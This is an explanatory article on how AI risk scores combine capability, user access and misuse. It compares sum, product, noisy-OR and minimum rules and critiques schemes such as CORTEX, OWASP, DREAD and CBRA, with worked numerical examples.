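# How AI risk scores combine capability, access and misuse

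## What an AI risk score is made of

An AI risk score is a number or a tier (such as "low" or "high") that stands for how much harm an AI system could cause. Companies, regulators and research institutes use these scores to compare systems and decide how much precaution each one needs. A score for deliberate misuse starts from separate judgements about what the system can do, who can use it or what it can reach, and how many people would try to do harm with it. A formula or table, called the composition rule, then combines those judgements into a single result. Two assessors who agree on every judgement can still rank the same systems in different orders if they use different composition rules.

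The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition does not specify how to combine them. The standard reading is to multiply the two, but a table with categories for likelihood and severity, such as "likely" and "severe", would fit the wording just as well.

Severity means how bad the harm is if it happens. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" suggests which harms to count: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These harms have no common unit, and the Act has no formula for converting between them, so anyone who wants a single number for severity has to decide how much property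 damage is as bad as a death.

### The factors

Capability is what an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists fourteen kinds of capability in an appendix to its safety and security chapter (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), including offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, manipulation, and operating autonomously. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

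Access has two senses, and a scheme that confuses them will produce muddled scores. User access is who can use the system, and system access is which tools, data and permissions the system has. The Code separates both from capability. It lists "capabilities to use tools" among the capabilities, but puts "access to tools" on a separate list of features of the model's set-up and surroundings. A model that knows how to operate payment software has that capability whether or not anyone gives it a login. The second list also includes release strategy and the number of users, which concern user access.

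An AI system can have narrow user access but very wide system access, or the reverse. An AI agent inside a company might have only ten authorised users but permission to change every server. Anyone can use a public chatbot, but one with no tools cannot change other systems. If a form has a single box for "access", two careful people could give opposite answers for either system.

The misuse factor is how many people would try to cause harm with the system, and how often. The closest entry in the Code is "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Capacity does not fit neatly into this factor, because a skilled attacker needs less help from the system, so what the system adds depends partly on who is using it.

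The definition of misuse also matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits the word to cases where a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It treats the system's honest mistakes, and harm the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as separate areas of risk. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is much wider. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, so it includes careless users who have no bad intent. For the same system, a count of misusers would presumably be far larger under the Act's definition than under DeepMind's.

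Safeguards are measures that reduce harm at a given level of capability. Shah and colleagues describe several, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and restricting it to vetted users. Because vetting works by narrowing user access, an assessor who lowers the user-access value for vetting and then lowers the score again for "safeguards" may be counting the same measure twice.

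### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The accompanying safety document, *System Card* (2026), confirms that they have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). Fable is open to the general public. Mythos has more permissive safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations, which at launch were a set of US organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported this difference in access.

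Fable's safeguards greatly limit the cyber capability its users can reach. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a classifier, a second AI model that considers the probe's result and decides whether to block the exchange. If it does, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. These classifiers triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With safeguards off, Mythos produced full working exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

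By the definition above, Fable has the same cyber capability as Mythos because they have the same weights. They differ in safeguards and user access. Testing Fable as the public uses it will give a much lower capability score, but that score already reflects the safeguards, so discounting it for them again would understate the risk. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos with safeguards off because it considered the underlying capability most relevant to its risk assessment.

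There are practical reasons to keep the two apart. Safeguards can fail. Anthropic, which developed Fable and also commissioned outside testing, judges that getting round Fable's safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. A thief who copied the weights would have the same model whether it was called Fable or Mythos. The difference also shows up in ordinary benchmarks. In the launch announcement, Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Mythos scores 60.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably reduce Fable's scores.

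User access also takes more than one value. Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. These customers can use the less restricted model through this product, but they can't ask it for whatever they like.

The EU's Code handles this sensibly. Under its glossary, one model may exist in many versions, with different tools or safeguards. For assessing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. For comparing models, it means one version. If a ranking listed "Claude 5.1" without naming the version, readers couldn't tell which version the user-access value refers to.

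### What scores are for

The most modest use of a risk score is to decide what to examine first. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index of 57 advanced AI tools for biology, built by RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It placed 13 tools in the "Red" tier, for high concern, and 15 in "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains that the composite score combines a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. More than 60% of the tools in the top tier are open source, but because availability is one of the inputs, open tools may have reached that tier partly because of how the score is built.

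Companies can also use risk scores to choose security controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) previews a scheme in which a company scores each AI system it uses and places it in a low, medium or high tier. The tier determines how many of roughly 240 security control objectives the company applies and how deeply. One input to the score is the system's permissions, which are a form of system access. The Alliance also suggests scoring suppliers this way and rescoring them when their contracts come up for renewal.

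The most consequential use of a risk score is deciding whether to release a model. Developers who sign the EU's Code define risk tiers (or other criteria) and use them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic has two tiers for cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs human input to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model completes large operations on its own and develops novel attacks. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2, but still added further safeguards to the public version. The tier was only one input to that decision, which seems right because it covers capability but not user access.

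### A score is not a probability

A probability is a claim about how likely an event is, such as "There is a 2% chance that someone uses this system to shut down a hospital network within a year." Because the claim specifies an event and a period, someone with records from enough systems and years could check whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

An expected loss multiplies the probability of each outcome by the size of the loss and adds up the results, so it has a unit. To take invented figures, a 2% yearly chance of losing $50 million comes to $1 million a year, and so does a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion. (Many people would worry more about the second case, which is a reason to report severity separately as well.)

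A typical score has no unit and doesn't refer to a specific event. The Cloud Security Alliance's examples range from a low-risk content helper, which scores 1, to an agent that can change permissions in a company's live systems, which scores 48. The 48 is not a probability, and the formula does not establish that the agent will cause 48 times the losses of the content helper. Scores between 0 and 1 mislead more easily because they look like probabilities. If nobody can name the event that a score of 0.7 refers to, the score can at best rank systems. Even that ranking may rest on inputs such as ratings from 1 to 5, which are ordinal, so an assessor can tell which rating is higher but not by how much.

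Ranking tools by risk is enough to decide which to examine first, but a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile needs to estimate the harm with and without it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is a step towards such estimates. It defines capability thresholds, such as an "AI Lab Coach" that could teach the specialised skills needed to synthesise viruses, and uses multiple sources of evidence to make estimates about them.

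### Three systems under four rules

Take three invented systems, A, B and C, with invented values from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). None of them describes a real model. Write *c* for capability, *u* for user access and *m* for the misuse factor, which is really a count of people and attempts, squeezed here onto the same scale as the others. Assume that safeguards and severity are the same for all three. Four simple composition rules are:

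- Sum: *c* + *u* + *m*.
- Product: *c* × *u* × *m*.
- Noisy-OR: 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *m*).
- Minimum: the smallest of *c*, *u* and *m*.

| System (invented) | Capability | User access | Misuse factor | Sum | Product | Noisy-OR | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.054 | 0.964 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.036 | 0.936 | 0.2 |
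| Order, highest first | | | | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B, C, A |

Four rules, four orders, and no input has changed. (Only the order within a column means anything. A's 1.6 and A's 0.054 are on different scales.)

Under the sum, A scores only 0.1 higher than B. A has 0.4 more capability and 0.4 less user access, which cancel out, so its lead comes from a misuse factor that is 0.1 higher. If A's misuse factor were 0.4 instead of 0.6, B would score higher.

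The product depends on ratios instead of differences. A has 1.8 times B's capability and 1.2 times its misuse factor, but only a fifth of its user access. Since 1.8 × 1.2 × 0.2 is about 0.43, A's score is less than half of B's. A's user access would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.23 to match B's score. Nearly doubling one factor does not make up for dividing another by five, even though the two changes affected the sum by equal amounts.

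Noisy-OR subtracts each factor from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. For A, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, so the score is 0.964. For C, it is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064, so the score is 0.936. For B, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the score is 0.875. Any single factor close to 1 is therefore enough to make the whole score high. A has high capability and C has wide user access, but B has no factor above 0.5, so it drops to last place.

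Under the minimum rule, only the lowest value counts. A's capability could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and its score would stay at 0.1. The minimum is the only one of the four rules that ranks C above A, even though C is lower on both capability and the misuse factor.

A safety team with time to examine only one of these systems in depth would pick A if it scored them with the sum or noisy-OR, and B if it used the product or the minimum.

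General statements about risk don't help much in choosing between the four rules. The EU's Code says that systemic risks may increase with a model's capabilities and reach, which is compatible with all four rules because raising a factor never lowers the score under any of them. The Code also describes a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors", which sounds partly like noisy-OR ("alone") and partly like the product ("in combination").

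An account of how the harm comes about would help in choosing a formula. If an attacker needs both a capable system and a way to use it, the score should be close to zero when user access is, even if capability is high. The product and the minimum both behave this way. Noisy-OR, applied to these three factors, gives a harmless system a high score because everyone can use it, which is hard to defend. It makes more sense for separate routes to the same harm. The sum has a less obvious problem, which is that an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.1 to the score whether ten people can use the system or ten million. Under the product, the effect of extra capability depends on access, but the formula still takes the three values as given, and a more capable system may well attract more people who want to misuse it.

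## Adding factors together

A weighted sum multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. For capability *c*, user access *u* and the misuse factor *m*, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*u* + *w*₃*m*

where the weights are positive and usually add up to 1. If they are all equal, *S* is the ordinary average.

In a weighted sum, as in a plain sum of the three factors, raising a factor by a given amount always raises the score by the same amount. For example, if the weights were 0.5 for capability, 0.3 for user access and 0.2 for the misuse factor, an extra 0.1 of capability would always add 0.05 to the score.

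Adding the factors also lets a rise in one fully offset a fall in another. If user access falls by 0.2, the score drops by 0.06, and a rise of 0.12 in capability restores it. This ratio stays the same down to zero access. Only the ends of the scale limit how much one factor can offset another. With these weights, a rise in capability from 0 to 1 more than offsets the loss of all user access, but a rise in access can't offset the loss of all capability.

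### Where addition is right, or close

Expected losses from different harms add up exactly, even if the harms tend to happen together. For example, if an AI system caused an average of $2 million a year in fraud and $1 million in data theft, the expected total would be $3 million a year. Adding losses this way requires a common unit and assumes that two harms together are no worse than the same two apart. That assumption may not hold for a hospital that loses its power and its network on the same day.

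If an attacker has several independent routes to the same harm, each with a small probability of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to the sum of those probabilities. For two routes with probabilities *a* and *b*, the exact chance is *a* + *b* − *ab*. If these are 2% and 3%, the chance is 4.94%, against a sum of 5%. Ten routes at 1% each give 9.6%, against a sum of 10%. The approximation fails when the probabilities are large. Ten routes at 20% each give 89%, against a meaningless sum of 200%.

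Neither argument justifies adding capability to user access. Fraud and data theft can each do damage without the other, and so can two routes to the same attack, but a single route usually requires both capability and access. An assessor can add separate estimates of the risk of fraud and the risk of data theft, but must still decide how to combine the factors within each estimate.

### Rough weights and Dawes's evidence

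The best argument for adding capability and access anyway is that a crude sum may rank cases well even if it gets the mechanism wrong. The psychologist Dawes collected the classic evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a weighted sum a "proper" linear model if its weights were fitted to known outcomes, and "improper" if they were set some other way, such as by intuition, by chance or by making them all equal.

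The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear match. Dawes and a colleague built the random models by fixing the direction of each variable's effect and drawing the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per example.

| Prediction | Human judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases | Best possible weights |
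|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, though the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students. The exception is the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients and 11 variables, or about 78 patients per variable. The data on grades had only 9 students per variable. Dawes says that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 observations per variable before they do better than equal ones.

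Assessors of AI misuse rarely have anything close to that. Often they have no measured outcome at all, and Dawes recommends improper models for that situation too. His example is a dispute in 1974 over which bullet the Denver police should use. Officials couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted the three equally and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. They found one that stopped people better than the standard bullet and was less apt to injure them, and the city adopted it. (Only eight bullets were not outclassed by some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.)

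The method requires someone to choose the right variables and put them on a common scale, which Dawes does by standardising them. Increasing a variable must also move the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Capability and user access probably meet this last condition, since more of either will rarely make misuse less likely.

One reason to be careful about carrying the result over to AI risk scores is that weights matter little only if the variables are not negatively correlated. For two uncorrelated variables *X* and *Y* on a common scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, so doubling the wrong weight has a limited effect on the ranking. But developers may restrict access to their most dangerous systems, as Anthropic does with Mythos, which would tend to make capability and user access negatively correlated. If their correlation were −0.5,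 the two sums would have a correlation of only 0.50. At −0.8, the sums wouldn't correlate at all, so the choice of weights would decide the ranking.

A high correlation can also hide large errors in a few cases. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products, *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, and equal weights still reached a correlation of 0.97. Or suppose that capability and user access are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that true risk is their product. Their sum then has a correlation of about 0.93 with true risk, which most psychologists would consider high. Yet their average gives a score of 0.5 to a system with maximum capability and no access, whose true risk is zero. A safety team may care about these unusual cases in particular.

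### Keeney and Raiffa's conditions

The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions under which a sum is exact, not just approximate, in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The engineer Panchal's lecture notes, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, summarise them. The conditions apply to a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher average number.

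The condition for a sum is additive independence. It holds if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not on which values occur together. To test it for two attributes, offer two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (*y*, *z*) and tails gives (*y*′, *z*′).
- Heads gives (*y*, *z*′) and tails gives (*y*′, *z*).

Each attribute has the same fifty-fifty chances in both tosses, and only the pairing differs. The utility function is additive if and only if the person is indifferent between the tosses for all values of *y* and *z*.

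Capability and user access are not additively independent, as two fair coin tosses show. The first toss gives either a highly capable system open to everyone or a weak system open to nobody. The second gives either a highly capable system open to nobody or a weak system open to everyone. Additive independence would require indifference between the tosses, because both give the same chance of high capability and the same chance of open access. But anyone worried about misuse should prefer the second toss, because only the first can produce a dangerous system that people can use.

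A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows the attributes to interact. It requires that a person's preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other, and vice versa. In Panchal's fire department example, a person says what certain arrival time for the first ladder truck would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes, once with the second truck's arrival fixed at 6 minutes and again with it fixed at 8. If the first truck's arrival time is utility independent of the second's, the two answers will be the same.

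Under mutual utility independence, the function for two attributes must have a particular form. Applied to a harm score for capability and user access, where 1 is the worst combination and 0 the most benign, it is

*S* = *pc* + *qu* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*cu*

Here *p* is the score for maximum capability with the lowest user access, and *q* is the score for the lowest capability with maximum user access. If *p* + *q* = 1, the last term disappears and leaves a weighted sum. Otherwise the function is called multiplicative, because adding a constant and rescaling turns it into a product of one term in *c* and one in *u*. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives a similar result for three or more attributes. Suppose one attribute is utility independent of all the others, and trade-offs between it and any other attribute do not depend on the rest. The function is then additive if the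 scaling constants (the counterparts of *p* and *q*) sum to 1, and multiplicative otherwise.

This lets an assessor choose the formula by answering two questions. Compared with the worst case, how bad is the most capable system if nobody can use it, and how bad is a harmless system that everyone can use? If both are half as bad, *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and the average is right. If both answers are close to zero, *S* is close to the plain product *cu*. If both are close to 1, *S* is close to *c* + *u* − *cu*, the noisy-OR rule. The theory assumes that each attribute still makes some difference when the other is at its lowest, so the plain product is only a limiting case. Panchal's own example of a pure product, *y*ᵅ*z*ᵝ, uses scales from 1 to 10, which never reach zero.

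These theorems are about people's preferences, though, and capability and access matter only because they can cause harm. If someone can estimate how likely harm is for each combination of factors, those estimates should determine the shape of the formula. Keeney also says that the additive and multiplicative forms may be good approximations when the assumptions don't hold precisely. That is a fair reason to add factors that vary over a narrow range, but a weak one if any factor can fall to zero.

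### A capable system that nobody can use

Suppose a hypothetical system has a capability of 1, user access of 0 and a misuse factor of 0.6. Its access is 0 because its developer has locked it on a disconnected machine and given nobody a login. With equal weights, it scores 0.53, which is higher than the 0.5 scored by a system in public use with 0.5 on every factor.

Changing the weights won't stop an additive score from counting capability when no users have access to the system. Capability still contributes *w*₁*c* unless *w*₁ is zero, and then capability wouldn't count for widely used systems either.

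A thief might copy the locked system, or the developer might release it next month, but an assessor can account for both risks without adding the factors. If theft is plausible, attackers' access isn't zero, and the assessor should enter a higher value for access. If release is plausible, the assessor can score the system again as it would be after release. Adding the factors gives the locked system roughly half marks without anyone having estimated the chance of either event.

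A scheme could instead check first whether anyone can access the system, and add the factors only if someone can. This helps when nobody has access, but does little for a system with five vetted users, which would pass the check and then get almost the full contribution from capability.

### Averages in software security

Two well-known schemes from ordinary software security show how much it matters which factors go into the same average. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, published by a non-profit in that field, rates eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and the size of the group) and four describe the vulnerability (how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the defenders are to detect an attack). The likelihood score is the average of these eight, and the impact score is a separate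 average of factors for either technical or business damage. Each average counts as low if it is below 3, medium from 3 to below 6, and high at 6 or more, and a table combines the two levels into an overall severity.

Access has little effect on the likelihood score, which is the average of eight factors. On the scale for group size, a vulnerability that only the developers could exploit rates 2, and one open to anonymous internet users rates 9. That difference adds less than 0.9 points to the average. High ratings on other factors can also offset a very low one. If an exploit is "theoretical", which rates 1, and the other seven factors are at 9, the likelihood score is 8, well inside the high band.

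DREAD, which Microsoft developed, puts everything into a single average. In a common version, an assessor rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10, and the score is

(damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) ÷ 5

A flaw that does no damage can therefore score 8 out of 10 if it is easy to find, easy to exploit, reliable and present for every user. OWASP's method prevents this by keeping likelihood and impact separate until the final table. But within each of the two, a high rating can still make up for a low one, even when the low one describes something the attacker needs.

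### CORTEX

For a scheme designed for AI, take the one that Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, published in August 2025. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, from prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in a model's input) to leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* on scales up to 5. The full formula is

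CORTEX score = 0.35 × *U*(*L*, *I*) + 0.15 × *C* + 0.15 × *G* + 0.10 × *T* + 0.10 × *E* + 0.15 × *R*

These are the default weights, which organisations can change. The five letters at the end are modifiers between 0 and 1:

- *C* is the sensitivity of the context, such as use with children or patients.
- *G* is the level of regulation or oversight that applies.
- *T* is technical exposure.
- *E* is exposure through deployment, including public access.
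- *R* is the risk that remains after safeguards.

The remaining term combines likelihood and impact by multiplication:

*U*(*L*, *I*) = 1 − e^(−*k* × *L* × *I*)

with *k* = 3. The published values come out right if *L* × *I* is first divided by 25, its maximum. CORTEX is therefore a product inside a sum.

Muhammad and colleagues score all 29 groups for a general-purpose public chatbot, with *C* = 0.70, *G* = 0.75, *T* = 0.60, *E* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.60. These modifiers add 0.105 + 0.1125 + 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.4375 to every score.

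| Vulnerability group | *L* | *I* | *U* | CORTEX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop abuse | 0 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.438 |
| Adversarial AI use across the infrastructure lifecycle | 1 | 2 | 0.213 | 0.512 |
| Surveillance misuse | 3 | 5 | 0.834 | 0.730 |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 | 5 | 0.950 | 0.770 |

For a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 2, the formula gives 0.4375 + 0.35 × 0.213 = 0.512. For surveillance misuse, with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5, it gives 0.4375 + 0.35 × 0.834, or 0.730 after allowing for rounding. The product of likelihood and impact is 7.5 times as large for surveillance misuse, but the final score is only 43% higher. The curve reduces the ratio from 7.5 to about 3.9, and adding 0.4375 in both cases reduces it further to about 1.43.

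The three rows with a likelihood above zero confirm the weight of 0.35 on *U*, allowing for rounding. Between the rows scoring 0.512 and 0.730, the score rises by 0.218 while *U* rises by 0.621, a slope of 0.351. Between the rows scoring 0.730 and 0.770, the slope is 0.345.

With these modifiers, every possible score for the chatbot lies between 0.438 and 0.770. CORTEX calls scores of 0.85 or more "Critical" and scores below 0.30 "Minimal", so no vulnerability in this chatbot could fall in either tier. The 29 groups rank in the same order as they would by *L* × *I* alone, because the modifiers are the same for every group.

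The modifiers matter when comparing deployments. The designers included them on the sound argument that the same vulnerability can pose different risks in different settings and under different legal rules. For example, a false answer that is a nuisance in a summarising tool could injure a patient if it came from a diagnostic assistant.

But that argument supports letting context change how much a vulnerability matters, which a sum doesn't do. A sum adds risk for a sensitive context even if nothing in that context is likely to go wrong. With the default modifiers for facial recognition in public surveillance, a vulnerability with a likelihood of 0 scores 0.595, the same as a vulnerability in the chatbot with a likelihood of 1 and the maximum impact of 5.

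CORTEX bases likelihood on how often a problem appears in the incident records, so a problem with a likelihood of 0 can still happen. Feedback loop abuse, for example, has three recorded incidents. A small minimum score for rare problems would be reasonable, but the formula would give the same 0.438 to a problem that couldn't happen.

Some of the modifiers also overlap. A high-risk classification under the EU AI Act puts both *C* and *G* in the same high bands, so the classification raises the score twice.

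Muhammad and colleagues sometimes describe their scheme as if its factors interacted. They report that the score for discriminatory outcomes responds mostly to *C* and *G*, and the score for prompt injection mostly to *T* and *C*. But with fixed weights, raising *G* by 0.05 adds 0.0075 to every vulnerability's score. They also report that lowering *R* from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03 in many simulation runs. Under their formula, the score should have fallen by 0.0075.

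The curve has a similar problem. It flattens as it rises, although the paper claims that it makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact escalate disproportionately. Raising *L* × *I* from 2 to 5 adds 0.238 to *U*, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The designers need a different formula if they want severe combinations to stand out and context to amplify them.

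## Multiplying factors

A product is the simplest formula in which one factor amplifies another. For capability *c*, user access *u* and the misuse factor *m*, the score is

*S* = *c* × *u* × *m*

An extra 0.1 of capability now adds 0.1 × *u* × *m* instead of a fixed amount. If any factor is zero, the score is zero, so the locked system with no users, which scored 0.53 as an average, now scores 0.

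Halving any factor halves the score. The invented system A, with a capability of 0.9, user access of 0.1 and a misuse factor of 0.6, scores 0.054. Cutting its capability to 0.45 lowers the score to 0.027, and so does cutting its access to 0.05. In a sum with equal weights, the cut in capability would lower the score nine times as much as the cut in access. Factors in a product can still compensate for one another, but they do so by ratio, so doubling one makes up for halving another.

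Weights work differently too. Multiplying capability by 5 multiplies every system's score by 5 and leaves the ranking as it was. To give capability more influence, a designer has to raise it to a power, as in the weighted geometric mean:

*G* = *c*^(*w*₁) × *u*^(*w*₂) × *m*^(*w*₃)

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the cube root of the product, or 0.378 for system A. It ranks systems in the same order as the plain product but stays on the scale of the factors, so a system with 0.5 on everything scores 0.5 instead of 0.125. Halving one factor lowers the equally weighted version by about 21%.

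Even without weights, the factors may have very unequal influence. The number of users might vary by a factor of a million, from ten to ten million, while an attacker's chance of success varies by a factor of ten, from 5% to 50%. If the assessor multiplies the raw numbers, access will determine most of the ranking. If the assessor first converts the number of users to a rating from 1 to 5, access will lose most of that influence. The choice of scale therefore affects the ranking much as the choice of weights does in a sum.

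Errors multiply as well. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 2, the product could be wrong by a factor of 8, though about 3.3 is more typical if the errors are independent. Low values need particular care because few assessors have evidence good enough to tell 0.01 from 0.001, and changing user access from one to the other cuts the product to a tenth. The same change lowers an ordinary average of three factors by only 0.003.

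### Threat as capability times intent

In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, a 1958 article about arms races, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat one state perceives in another equals the other's estimated capability times its estimated intent. On this view a well-armed ally is no threat, and neither is a hostile state with no means of attack. Neither estimate has a natural unit, so the multiplication is more a way to express the idea that a threat requires both capability and intent than a calculation anyone could do.

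The US government later used a product to help distribute money. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security had to divide counter-terrorism grants between places. Masse, O'Neil and Rollins (2007) traced its methods for the Congressional Research Service in *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology*. At first the department went mainly by population. For 2004 and 2005 it added threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From 2006 it used

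Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a RAND study (Willis and colleagues, 2005), had defined these terms so that their product is exactly the expected damage. Threat is the probability of an attack. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack, if it happens, causes damage. Consequence is the expected damage from an attack that causes some. In an invented example, a 1% yearly chance of attack, a 20% chance that the attack does damage and an average damage of $500 million when it does give an expected loss of $1 million a year.

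Unlike Singer's product, that result has a unit and refers to an event. It still depends on estimating the terms properly, and the risk analyst Cox has objected that threat isn't a fixed input, because attackers respond to defences.

### What the argument for multiplying assumes

The case for multiplying capability, access and misuse rests on three premises:

- Harm through the system requires every factor.
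- Each value is a probability or a rate, conditional on the values before it.
- Zero on each scale means a complete absence of the factor.

If all three conditions hold, the product follows from the rules of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year try to cause a certain harm with a system, 10% of them get access to it, and 1% of those with access succeed. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year.

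The claim that harm requires every factor is close to true for a single route through a single system, but it is false for harm in general, because people attacked hospitals and power grids before AI systems could help them. A capability of zero means that the system contributes nothing, but a hospital may still be in danger. A misuse factor of zero rules out deliberate misuse but not accidents. The score therefore has to refer only to misuse through this system, because otherwise a zero will wrongly suggest that no harm is possible.

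People can agree that several factors matter together without having to multiply them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, three dimensions from a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and reports the results as zones. No model it tested in 2025 crossed the "yellow line" for cyber offence, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Taking the minimum of the factors, like multiplying them, gives zero whenever one factor is zero. But if two factors are each 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.25, and knowing that harm needs both factors isn't enough to decide which number is right.

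Multiplying factors gives a valid probability only if each factor is a probability conditional on the ones before it, and most scores don't meet this condition. A capability score of 0.7 is usually not a probability at all. Even when the factors are probabilities, they can be the wrong ones. In an invented example, 10% of would-be attackers get past a developer's vetting, and the system would enable 2% of all would-be attackers to succeed. Multiplying gives 0.2%. But people who can get past vetting are probably more skilled than the rest, so the assessor needs the success rate among them. If that rate is 10%, the answer is 1%, five times as high.

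Multiplying ratings requires a scale with a true zero, because otherwise renumbering the scale can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one system is rated 9 for capability and 1 for access on a scale from 0 to 9, and another is rated 5 and 2. Their products are 9 and 10, so the second system ranks higher. Renumbering the scale from 1 to 10 adds 1 to every rating and changes the products to 20 and 18, so the first system now ranks higher, though neither system has changed. Adding the ratings gives sums of 10 and 7 before the renumbering and 12 and 9 after it, so the order stays the same.

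User counts and success rates have a true zero, but benchmark scores often don't. A model that guesses on four-option questions will score about 25%, and a model that fails every task on a very hard test might still help a beginner a little. Ratings from 1 to 5 have no zero.

### CBRA

The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme for companies is a product of four ratings. The formula in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is

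System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can decide and act without human approval. Permission, a form of access, is what the system can read, change, run or delegate. Impact is the most harm that one adverse event could plausibly do. The scheme has no misuse factor because it starts from the worst that could happen through either a mistake or misuse.

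The published paper is inconsistent about its scale. The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring table has three levels (low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3). In one worked example, a tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 on all four factors, which correctly gives a score of 1. In the other, an agent that can change access policies in a company's live systems gets 3, 2, 3 and 3. Those ratings multiply to 54, but the published score is 48.

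Four ratings from 1 to 3 cannot multiply to 48. Ratings on a five-point scale could, for example 4, 3, 2 and 2, but changing just one of the agent's ratings would not be enough. The error is small, but it suggests that nobody recalculated the main example before publication.

On the three-level scale, multiplying the ratings instead of adding them also changes the ranking less than it seems to. The table lists every possible sum of four ratings and the products that can occur with each sum.

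| Sum of the four ratings | Possible products |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
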